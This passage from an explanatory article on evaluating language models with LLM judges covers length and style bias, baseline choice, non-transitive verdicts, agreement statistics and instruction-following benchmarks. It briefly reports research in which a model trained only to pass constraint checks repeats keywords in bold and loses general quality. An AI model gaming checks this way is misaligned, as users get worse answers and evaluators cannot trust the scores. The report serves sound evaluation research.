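Li and colleagues added a similar correction to Arena-Hard, called style control. It adjusts for headers, bold text and lists as well as length. With this correction, the detailed Llama answers lost their advantage, scoring 39.8 against 41.7 for the ordinary ones. But when the researchers asked Llama for more formatting, its raw score barely changed, from 44.5 to 44.9, while its style-controlled score was almost 7 points below that of the ordinary answers. The scores alone can't show whether the formatting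 had hidden a real decline in content or the correction subtracted too much.

### Matching the length of the reference answers

Hu and colleagues avoid the difference in length from the start. Their method, AdapAlpaca, compares each of a model's answers with a GPT-4 answer to the same AlpacaEval prompt in the same length range. There are five ranges: up to 200 words, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000. A 350-word answer, for example, is compared with the 200–400-word reference. The score is an ordinary win rate, with parity at 50%.

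They tested it on GPT-4's own answers under three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People compared the same answers, once with the standard AlpacaEval references and once with the references of matching length:

| Prompt | People, standard references | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | People, matched references | AdapAlpaca |
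|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues object that the length-controlled win rate differs greatly from people's preferences, by as much as 24 points for the concise answers. That comparison isn't quite fair, because people chose between answers of different lengths, while the regression predicts their preferences if the lengths were equal. Comparisons using length-matched references are closer to what the regression predicts. Against those, the length-controlled win rate is off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and AdapAlpaca by about 1 point each time. So the objection is still partly right, although it rests on three prompts to a single model that was also the baseline and the judge.

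Matching lengths also changes how much a model appears to gain from training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and often makes its answers longer. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of TÜLU 2 before and after DPO. The smallest model's average answer grew from 204 words to 283. Its win rate rose by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval, from 3.6% to 8.3%, but by only 3.2 points on AdapAlpaca, from 5.8% to 9.0%. The larger models gained 6.5 and 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 5.1 and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca.

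These figures understate the difference, because a percentage point near 0% corresponds to a larger change on the Bradley-Terry scale than one near 50%. On that scale, the gains with matched references are between a third and almost a half smaller than the gains on AlpacaEval. The improvement from DPO seems to be real, but a substantial part of the apparent improvement disappears when the references are as long as the answers.

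### Whether length is part of quality

The methods differ mostly in their assumptions about what makes an answer good. A raw win rate is not corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. This is reasonable if users want the extra information, and people in Hu and colleagues' test chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time.

Length control treats the whole effect of length as a distortion. This makes scores harder to manipulate, but it can also remove credit for useful content, since a thorough answer is nearly always longer than a superficial one. WildBench uses a milder rule that turns a "slightly better" verdict into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, and does not change clear wins.

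AdapAlpaca compares each answer with a reference of similar length, so it measures how well a model uses a given number of words but not whether that number was sensible. In Hu and colleagues' example, the question is whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant answer to the short standard reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was about as long as the answer, GPT-4 and people both preferred the reference, but the answer's needless length no longer counted against it. If a user asks for one sentence and a model writes 700 words, comparing the answer with a 700-word reference would hide the model's failure to follow the instruction. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that adjusting a reference's length can change its quality.

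Which of these methods is right depends on the claim. If the claim is that users will like a model's answers, length should count towards the score. Reporting the raw and length-controlled win rates together, along with the average answer length, helps show whether fine-tuning has made a model more capable or only made its answers longer. If the raw win rate rises and the controlled one doesn't, the extra length probably explains the gain.

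### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

As models improve, strong models' win rates against a fixed baseline all approach 100%, and real differences between them become too small to measure. Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of prompts. If the baseline is as good as B, the win rates will be 60% for A and 50% for B. If B instead beats an older baseline 95% of the time, A will beat it 96.6% of the time, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.6, or 8 prompts out of 500.

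By late 2024, the leading models' scores on the first version of Arena-Hard had begun to bunch together. That version used the March 2023 GPT-4 as its baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a published table of verdicts from the benchmark, the top ten models average between 0.67 and 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.002 separates third place from fifth.

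Arena-Hard v2.0 has a newer baseline. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a collection of published results, lists OpenAI's o3-mini at exactly 50, the score a baseline gets against itself. The benchmark's judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. AlpacaEval 2 uses the GPT-4 Turbo preview of November 2023 as both baseline and judge, so a 50% score means parity with a model almost three years old.

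A baseline that is too strong causes the same problem as one that is too weak. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the baseline for Arena-Hard 2.0. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't help rank the other models. The researchers call a prompt informative for two models if the two models' results against the baseline differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the best baseline of the 22.

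The judges also compared all 22 models with one another, to show how much the choice of baseline affected the rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, changing the baseline shifted agreement with this full ranking by up to 0.14 on Kendall's tau. For the other four judges, the largest change was between 0.13 and 0.19. Models in the middle of the ranking made the best baselines, and the strongest and weakest made the worst. Which models rank in the middle depends on the models being tested, so a baseline has to be replaced as they improve.

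Researchers can test a baseline on a few prompts before running a full evaluation. With only ten prompts and at least three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could estimate fairly well which baselines would be informative, and the strongest and weakest models consistently ranked among the three least informative. A test that distinguishes narrow from clear wins needed about 930 prompts to detect a small difference between two models, compared with 1,143 for a test that only counts wins and losses.

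### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Even with a well-chosen baseline, ranking models by their win rates assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, A should beat B. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 20 models and the AlpacaEval prompts. They used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, showed every pair of answers in both orders, and repeated each judgment to reduce random variation.

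GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) on 3.98% of prompts when the models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.45% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5's preferences formed cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, however different the models were. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. Position bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5's three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts.

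Position bias explains only some of the cycles. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging both orders and averaging reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with a random order, but some cycles remained even on prompts where swapping the order never changed its preferences. The judge may be applying different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more complete. Adding a checklist to the prompt reduced the cycles slightly, while asking for written reasoning reduced position bias but produced more cycles. Allowing ties also produced more cycles.

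The cycles mostly averaged out over the whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues found no three models whose overall win rates formed a cycle when the judge saw both orders, but there were smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level at 50% against each other, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

Small inconsistencies were enough to change the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% kept their place from one ranking to another. These figures don't show how far models that changed place moved, which matters because a swap between two nearly equal models is less worrying than a fall of ten places.

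Rankings can also change with the baseline when the judge is perfectly consistent. For example, a judge might rank three models A-B-C on one prompt, B-C-A on a second and C-A-B on a third. Each ranking is transitive, but A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Models with different strengths can produce this pattern under any judge, including a human. A better judge would reduce the dependence on the baseline but might not remove it.

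The AlpacaEval regression also has this limit. Dubois and colleagues point out that once fitted for one baseline, it can predict the leaderboard for any other. But these predictions come from differences between the models' coefficients, so they can't reveal when comparing two particular models directly would give a different result.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. The ranking then doesn't depend on a single baseline, and in their test it agreed slightly better with human votes. However, adding a model to a list of 20 takes 20 sets of comparisons instead of one. They also tested a method that starts a new model against one opponent and chooses the next according to the result, much as a chess tournament pairs players with similar scores. This method takes about five sets of comparisons for a list of that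 size and agreed with human votes almost equally well.

Comparing only two models doesn't require a third as an anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using a natural baseline where one exists. For a fine-tuned or compressed model, that baseline is the original model. Comparing the two directly avoids assuming transitivity, which is least reliable for models of similar strength. It also avoids wasting prompts on which both models would have beaten, or both lost to, a third model.

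## Checking judge scores against human ratings

A well-chosen baseline shows which of two models the judge rates higher. To find out whether people would rate the same one higher, researchers ask people to grade some of the same answers and check how closely the two sets of grades match. Researchers can measure this match in several ways, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another.

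### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers that get the same verdict from the judge and a person, but some matches happen by chance. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which announced Arena-Hard, compared GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as judges on a scale with five verdicts. It counted verdicts at most one step apart as "soft" agreement. The two judges reached 80% soft agreement, while judges picking verdicts at random would reach 52%.

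Chance matters even more when most answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 answers:

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Person: good | 90 | 4 |
| Person: bad | 5 | 1 |

The judge and the person agreed on 91 of the 100 answers, but the judge identified only one of the six that the person rated bad. Rating every answer good would have matched the person's ratings on 94.

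Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. In the example it is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896, so kappa is 0.014/0.104, or 0.13. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the rule that labels everything good gets 0.

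Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. A judge that correctly labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are good, but 0.43 if 95% are. This makes kappas from different tests hard to compare, so reporting the judge's accuracy on good and bad answers separately helps.

Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters, missing grades and disagreements of different sizes:

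α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical grades, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so a 2 against a 9 counts far more than an 8 against a 9. Alpha can be low even when the grades are close. If a person grades four answers 8, 9, 8, 9 and the judge grades them 8, 8, 9, 9, their grades never differ by more than a point, yet alpha is only 0.125. The judge doesn't tell these four answers apart the way the person does, but the low alpha doesn't show whether the judge could recognise a bad answer.

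Rank correlation compares only the order of the grades, while mean error compares their level. In Tiwari's study of two small judges, LLaMA's grades differed from the human average by a mean of 27.7 points out of 100 and were 23.0 points too high overall. Qwen's differed by 18.6 points and were 9.5 too high. The study's weak correlations couldn't have revealed that the grades were too high, because adding 23 points to every grade leaves a correlation unchanged. A low mean error, however, doesn't show that a judge can rank answers. If people's grades all lie between 6 and 8, a judge that gives every answer a 7 is never off by more than a point, but it doesn't rank them.

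LLM judges can score far too low or far too high compared with human ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored customer-service conversations on several metrics. In the telecom conversations, a human annotator's scores were three to six times the judges' on two safety metrics, but only 12% to 27% of the judges' on reaching the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors.

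The same study shows how averaging can overstate agreement between human annotators. This annotator's scores correlated at 0.90 and 0.98 with those of two others, but those correlations were calculated from 54 averages covering nine metrics, not from scores for single conversations. Some metrics average close to 1 and others close to 0.1, so annotators' averages could correlate strongly even if the annotators didn't agree about any particular conversation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show agreement in the usual sense.

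### The MT-Bench study of 2023

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from a human study that Zheng and colleagues ran on MT-Bench. Six models answered the benchmark's 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Each person judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers asked them to use the tie button sparingly and let them see reference solutions for some mathematics and reasoning questions.

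The researchers defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it in two ways. The first included ties, and counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped. The second used only comparisons where both raters picked a winner.

| | Ties included, first / second turn | Ties excluded, first / second turn |
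|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% / 66% | 85% / 85% |
| GPT-4 grading single answers, and a person | 60% / 59% | 85% / 84% |
| Two people | 63% / 67% | 81% / 82% |
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% |

The paper's best-known claim is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. This claim uses the figures that exclude ties. In those figures, GPT-4 agrees with people slightly more often than people agree with each other, but on the second turn that lead disappears when ties are included. Excluding ties also removed 36% of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts.

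Excluding ties can make weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. On a sample of about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time without ties, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the models' win rates, from about 70% for similar models (guessing would give 50%) to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The 85% average includes easy pairs, such as GPT-4 against the raw LLaMA-13B, so 70% is probably the more relevant figure for comparing a model with a lightly modified version of it.

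### Why a judge can match people better than they match each other

Zheng and colleagues use an example to explain why their figure for agreement among people may be low compared with the figure for GPT-4. If three people vote A, A and B on a question, only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3.

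A judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with individual people more often than they agree with each other, because its choices have no individual variation. If each person independently picks the more popular of two answers 80% of the time, two people agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²), while the judge agrees with each person on 80%.

A higher agreement score than a human rater's doesn't make an LLM judge a better judge of quality. If two of three raters prefer a fluent answer with an arithmetic mistake, while the third checks the sum, a judge that sides with the first two gets a higher agreement score than the rater who was right.

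Comparing both people and GPT-4 with the majority human vote seems to reverse the result. On the first turn, with ties excluded, people matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 did so 85% of the time. But each person's own vote helped to decide the majority. If two or three people voted on each question and any two of them agreed 81% of the time, each would match the majority about 90% of the time. This comparison is therefore biased towards people, just as the pairwise one is biased towards GPT-4.

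The alternative annotator test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace a human annotator. Researchers leave out each person in turn and check, for each answer, whether the judge or the omitted person comes closer to the remaining people's grades. The judge passes if it does about as well as at least half of the people it is compared with, after a margin in its favour because it costs less.

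In the example with votes of A, A and B, suppose the judge votes A. The judge and the person left out are each compared only with the other two people, so no vote is compared with itself. If the person who voted B is left out, the judge matches both remaining people and the omitted person matches neither. If someone who voted A is left out, the judge and that person each match one of the remaining two.

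A judge that passes can stand in for one annotator from that group. This is a modest claim if the annotators disagree a lot, because the omitted annotator then predicts the others' grades badly and the judge has a lower score to beat. The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with most of the annotators.

### Ranking models and grading answers

A judge can rank models well even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of 500 prompts, and the judge has a 30% chance of getting each preference wrong. It will prefer A on about 54% of prompts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Random variation is only about two percentage points, so A still comes out ahead about 97% of the time. However, the measured gap between the models shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8.

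Averaging doesn't help when the errors all favour the same model. Suppose people prefer A on 55% of prompts and the judge is right on 85% of them, but every mistake favours B, perhaps because B's formatting is more attractive. The judge gives A a 40% win rate and ranks the models in the wrong order, even though it is right much more often than the judge in the first example.

Researchers need to check judge scores separately for single answers and for whole models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* introduced a collection that includes 16,038 human preferences between answers from 20 models. Accuracy on single pairs of answers and rank correlation across models appeared to measure different things in its results. LMArena suggests that accuracy may be more useful when scores are used to rank individual answers, as in training.

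Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in interview research. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, they asked five models to say in one sentence what a speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 answers, and trained raters graded 60 of them, with three raters per answer. When the researchers compared models, Claude's scores followed the broad direction of the human ratings but differed substantially from them in size. On single excerpts, its grades for correctness and for faithfulness to the context didn't match the human ratings well, especially when the meaning wasn't literal.

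The comparison of the five models is weak evidence because people graded only 12 answers from each. Some of the mismatch may also come from different criteria, since the raters graded accuracy, preservation of nuance and coherence, while the judge used a commercial service's standard metrics. Han and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to eliminating poor models than to replacing human raters, which seems reasonable given such a small sample.

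### Two correlations with Chatbot Arena

Researchers usually check a benchmark's ranking of models against Chatbot Arena's, which is based on users' votes. The site had collected more than 240,000 votes by early 2024, and the paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that these votes agreed well with expert raters' judgments. Dubois and colleagues call the site a "silver standard" because its users may notice surface features more than factual accuracy.

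Dubois and colleagues report that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But LMSYS published a table of 20 leading models the same month that gives length-controlled AlpacaEval a correlation of only 0.908. The 38 models Dubois and colleagues used probably covered a wider range of ability, and models that differ more are easier to rank correctly.

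How much of the gap this explains can be estimated from the formula for Spearman correlation when there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (mean squared difference in rank) / (*n*² − 1)

With 38 models, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that the mean squared difference in rank is 4.8, so the benchmark typically misplaces a model by about 2.2 places. The same error in a list of 20 models would give a correlation of 0.93. The reported 0.908 corresponds to an error of 2.5 places in a list that size.

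The shorter list therefore accounts for about 70% of the gap. It may account for nearly all of it, because 0.98 is rounded, and a true value of 0.975 would predict 0.91 for 20 models. The estimate assumes that the benchmark misplaces strong models by as many places as weak ones, which can't be checked without the ratings behind both lists. The rest of the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, since a correlation of 0.91 over 20 models has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.75 to 0.97.

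The same uncertainty applies to comparisons between benchmarks. The improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 had a p-value of 0.07, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The correlation also depends on which human ranking is used. Arena, the site's operator, can adjust its ratings for length and formatting, because people may prefer longer and more attractive answers. In their later paper on Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues compared benchmarks with two human rankings of the same 20 models. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.919 with the ordinary ranking for English prompts, and Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.932. With a style-adjusted ranking for hard English prompts, AlpacaEval's correlation fell to 0.881 and Arena-Hard's rose to 0.949, or to 0.986 with its own style correction. The 98.6% correlation in the paper's abstract comes from this last combination, where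 the human ranking's prompts and style correction resemble the benchmark's.

None of these correlations shows that a benchmark can compare a model with a slightly modified version of itself. Two models that similar would usually rank next to each other, so a typical error of two places is enough to reverse their order.

### Separability

A correlation can be high even when most of the differences between scores are too small to trust. LMSYS also reported separability, the share of model pairs that a benchmark can separate with confidence. A third measure, agreement with confidence, covers only the pairs that Chatbot Arena can separate. A benchmark gets +1 for a pair if it confidently ranks the two models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, −1 if it confidently ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate them. The score is the average over those pairs.

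| | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 85.8% | – | – |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.1% | 91.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 83.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 89.1% | 94.1% |

The text of the announcement gives MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6%, while the table gives 26.1%. The figure in the text is almost certainly a slip, because 22.6% is MT-Bench's separability. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so MT-Bench separated 43 of them and Chatbot Arena 163. If MT-Bench ordered all 43 of its pairs correctly, its agreement would be 43/163, or 26.4%, close to the table's 26.1%.

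MT-Bench's agreement with people was low because its 80 questions were rarely enough to separate two models. When it could separate them, its ranking almost always matched people's.

Li and colleagues revised the agreement score to 26.6% in their table but repeated 22.6% in their text. They also define the score as an average over all pairs. Under that definition, it could not exceed separability, but it does for both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, so their figures seem to follow the original definition.

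A judge can separate models well and still rank them incorrectly. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as Arena-Hard's judge, separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement fell from 89.1% to 66.7% and the correlation from 0.94 to 0.77. Claude was more lenient, especially with small mistakes in code and mathematics. One open model, Yi-34B, rose from 23.1 to 46.6.

LMSYS also used each benchmark to estimate the probability that one model is better than another. It scored these estimates with the Brier score, their average squared error, which penalises confident mistakes most. Lower is better, and Arena-Hard got 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. MT-Bench scored better than AlpacaEval, although it separated far fewer pairs of models, because its estimates were seldom confidently wrong.

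Li and colleagues found that combining judges helped a little. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4 Turbo as a judge raised Arena-Hard's separability from 87.4% to 89.5% and its correlation from 0.932 to 0.965.

### What people and judges find hard

A judge that agrees well with people on average may still fail on answers that people find easy to grade. The 2026 paper *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* looked for such cases in 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had graded each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, graded the same summaries.

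The researchers analysed the human and LLM grades separately with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing. It describes the odds of each grade against the one below it:

log [P(grade *c* + 1) / P(grade *c*)] = summary quality − rater severity − dimension severity − threshold *c*

The fitted model separates the quality of a summary from the strictness of its raters, and it predicts each rater's grade. In the paper, a summary counts as hard to judge on a given dimension if its actual grades are far from these predictions.

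The LLMs' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.371 with the human raters' estimates. For hardness, the correlation was only 0.089 over the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension. Noise probably explains some of this low correlation, because each hardness estimate is based on the errors of a few raters. It is less likely to explain the differences between dimensions. For consistency, which in this dataset means whether a summary matches the facts in its article, 74.7% of cases were hard for the LLMs and 50.8% for people. For coherence, fewer cases were hard for the LLMs (34.8%) than for people (57.3%).

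These results suggest that people should check the factual claims in summaries even when a judge's overall correlation with human ratings looks acceptable. The judges were small, though, and stronger ones might assess facts more accurately.

How well the judges' scores matched human ratings depended more on the choice of human raters than on the size of the judges. Keeping only the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters raised the correlation for quality from 0.371 to 0.408. Comparing those seven with the experts alone raised it to 0.688.

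Disagreement among human raters also limits how well a judge's scores can correlate with the human average. If the reliability of that average is *r*, meaning the share of its variation that isn't noise, even a perfect judge can be expected to reach a correlation of only √*r*. A reliability of 0.5 gives a limit of about 0.71, so a correlation of 0.6 would be close to the best possible. The same correlation would be disappointing if the human average had almost no noise.

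Noise in the human ratings can't explain the weak correlations in Tiwari's study. The nine raters' grades had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so their mean has a reliability of about 0.996. People grading free text rarely agree that closely, so the study is worth repeating with other raters.

### When more than one grade is right

Raters can disagree without either being wrong when the instructions and the answer leave more than one grade correct, which is called rating indeterminacy. LMSYS describes coding questions where Claude 3 Opus picked the simpler answer, which would teach the user more, while GPT-4 Turbo picked the more practical one. Both are valid ways to judge, and if the instructions don't specify which matters, adding raters will only show which view is more common.

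Many of the disagreements between GPT-4 and human raters in the 2023 MT-Bench study seem to have been between two defensible verdicts. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and wanted to change their vote in 34%. In the remaining 41%, they found GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their own. Some may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation, since they saw no equally fluent argument for the other side.

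When more than one grade is acceptable, measuring agreement with human ratings can make a worse judge look better. Suppose that 3 and 4 are both acceptable grades for each of 100 answers, and that human raters who must choose one pick 3 for 80 of them. A judge that always gives a 4 agrees with the raters only 20% of the time, although none of its grades is wrong. Another judge gives a 3 to 90 answers and an unacceptable 1 to the other 10. If the raters also picked 3 for 80% of those 90 answers, this judge agrees with them 72% of the time.

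Researchers can avoid this by asking raters to mark every grade they would accept, then counting the judge as wrong only when its grade is outside that set. By this measure, the first judge makes no mistakes and the second makes ten. The method takes more of the raters' time and can miss a judge's mistakes if the raters accept nearly every grade. When the disagreement comes from a vague criterion, rewriting the rubric is often better, for example by specifying whether a coding answer should teach the user or simply work.

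## Judging whether instructions were followed

Instruction-following should be one of the easier things to judge. People can reasonably disagree about whether a travel post is engaging, but not about whether every sentence in it starts with the letter A. However, a judge can grade a related quality instead, such as whether the answer is pleasant to read or on topic.

### A polite answer that disobeys

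Suppose a user writes: "Tell my neighbours that the water will be off on Friday from 9 to noon. Use exactly two sentences and don't apologise." One model replies: "The water will be off on Friday from 9 to noon. Please fill any bottles you need beforehand." Another replies: "Dear neighbours, I'm so sorry, but the water will be off this Friday from 9 to noon. You may want to fill the kettle and a few bottles the evening before. Thank you for your patience, and do knock if you need a hand!"

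The second notice is warmer and more detailed, but its three sentences and apology break the constraints. A judge with the MT-Bench prompt might count this against helpfulness, but the prompt's list of qualities doesn't specify how much to deduct. The judge could easily give the second notice an 8 and the first a 6.

A program that counts sentences would mark the second notice as a failure. It could also search for "sorry" and "apologise", but it would miss "please forgive the short notice". A judge with a list of requirements would check whether the notice gives the day and time (yes), has exactly two sentences (no) and avoids apologising (no). The second notice would score one out of three, or zero if an answer has to meet every requirement.

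### Code that checks constraints

IFEval has about 540 prompts with 25 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Its programs check things like length, keywords, capital letters and valid JSON. Results include both the share of constraints met and the share of prompts where the answer met all of them. The second is usually lower, because a single broken constraint fails the whole prompt. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet every constraint in a five-constraint prompt only 59% of the time.

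Code checks are cheap and give the same result every time, whereas *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes LLM judging as costly and hard to reproduce. But code checks can fail a response that follows the instruction. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval, gives the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the phrase in bold, the formatting marks can prevent an exact match. Many papers therefore report both a strict score and a loose one, which ignores some formatting and any opening or closing line.

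IFEval no longer separates models well. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out that many models score above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They built IFBench by adding constraints from a new set of 58 types to 300 prompts written by real users. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

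The paper concludes that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately chose harder constraints for IFBench. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained models on IFEval's types of constraint but with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. At least part of a high IFEval score can therefore come from practice on particular constraints.

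Code also can't check whether an answer is any good. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requested an answer with at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted passages. A model the researchers had trained to pass such checks repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

That is an extreme case, but the same training also made ordinary answers measurably worse. The researchers rewarded TÜLU, an 8-billion-parameter model, only for meeting constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

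They also removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to grade how well each answer addressed the remaining task. GPT-4.1 graded the original model's answers higher than the trained model's. The trained model had become better at following constraints but worse at the task itself, so the judge, which never saw the constraints, was right to grade it lower. Neither measure alone could have shown both changes.

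The researchers then gave the model a bonus if its answer met the constraints and also scored well with a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. They deducted points if the answer met the constraints but scored badly. The trained model reached 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its starting score, but only 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. It avoided most of the loss in general quality but gave up about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench.

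### A judge with a list of requirements

Many requirements, such as "write for a ten-year-old" or "don't take sides", can't be checked by a simple program. InFoBench splits each instruction into small requirements, and an LLM judge checks the answer against each one separately. FollowBench adds constraints to a prompt one step at a time, which shows how many a model can handle before it starts to miss some. Its constraints concern content, situation, style, format and examples to imitate. According to *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (2024), the answers are checked by rules, GPT-4 or both, depending on the category. ComplexBench also uses a judge and tests instructions that combine several kinds of constraint.

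In September 2026, Zheng, Yu and colleagues published scores for small Qwen models on all five benchmarks, using newer judges where OpenAI had withdrawn the original ones. They counted an answer as correct only if it met every requirement. The table shows two models' scores before and after training with a method that gives separate feedback on each constraint.

| Benchmark | Checked by | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before / after | Qwen3-4B, before / after |
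|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Code | 43.6% / 76.0% | 83.8% / 86.1% |
| IFBench | Code | 15.3% / 28.2% | 29.9% / 37.6% |
| FollowBench | Mostly a judge | 34.2% / 43.8% | 57.8% / 58.4% |
| InFoBench | Judge | 37.0% / 46.4% | 55.3% / 57.4% |
| ComplexBench | Judge | 48.2% / 54.8% | 70.6% / 71.0% |

The smaller model gained 32 points on IFEval but only 7 to 10 on the three benchmarks that use a judge, so a large gain on IFEval is a poor guide to how much a model has improved at following instructions that code can't check. One reason for the gap may be that the researchers used IFEval and IFBench to choose the settings for their training method.

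An LLM judge given a checklist of requirements can assess tone, audience and meaning, and its results show which requirement an answer broke, but it misses faults that aren't on the list. A judge that gives one overall grade can detect any fault, including dullness or falsehood, but the grade doesn't show what affected it or how much a broken instruction counted.

### Pairs where the worse answer looks better

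Agreement with ordinary human votes is a weak test of whether a judge can recognise when an answer doesn't follow the instruction, because those votes also reflect taste. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test designed to separate instruction-following from taste. Each of its 419 pairs of answers has one that follows the instruction and one that doesn't.

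The researchers took 100 of the pairs from existing collections of human preferences, removing or repairing cases where neither answer was objectively better. They built the other 319 to mislead judges. One method was to take a stronger model's answer to a similar but different instruction and use it as the worse answer. For example, a question about washing a wool jumper might get an excellent guide to washing jeans. The researchers then discarded most of the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got right.

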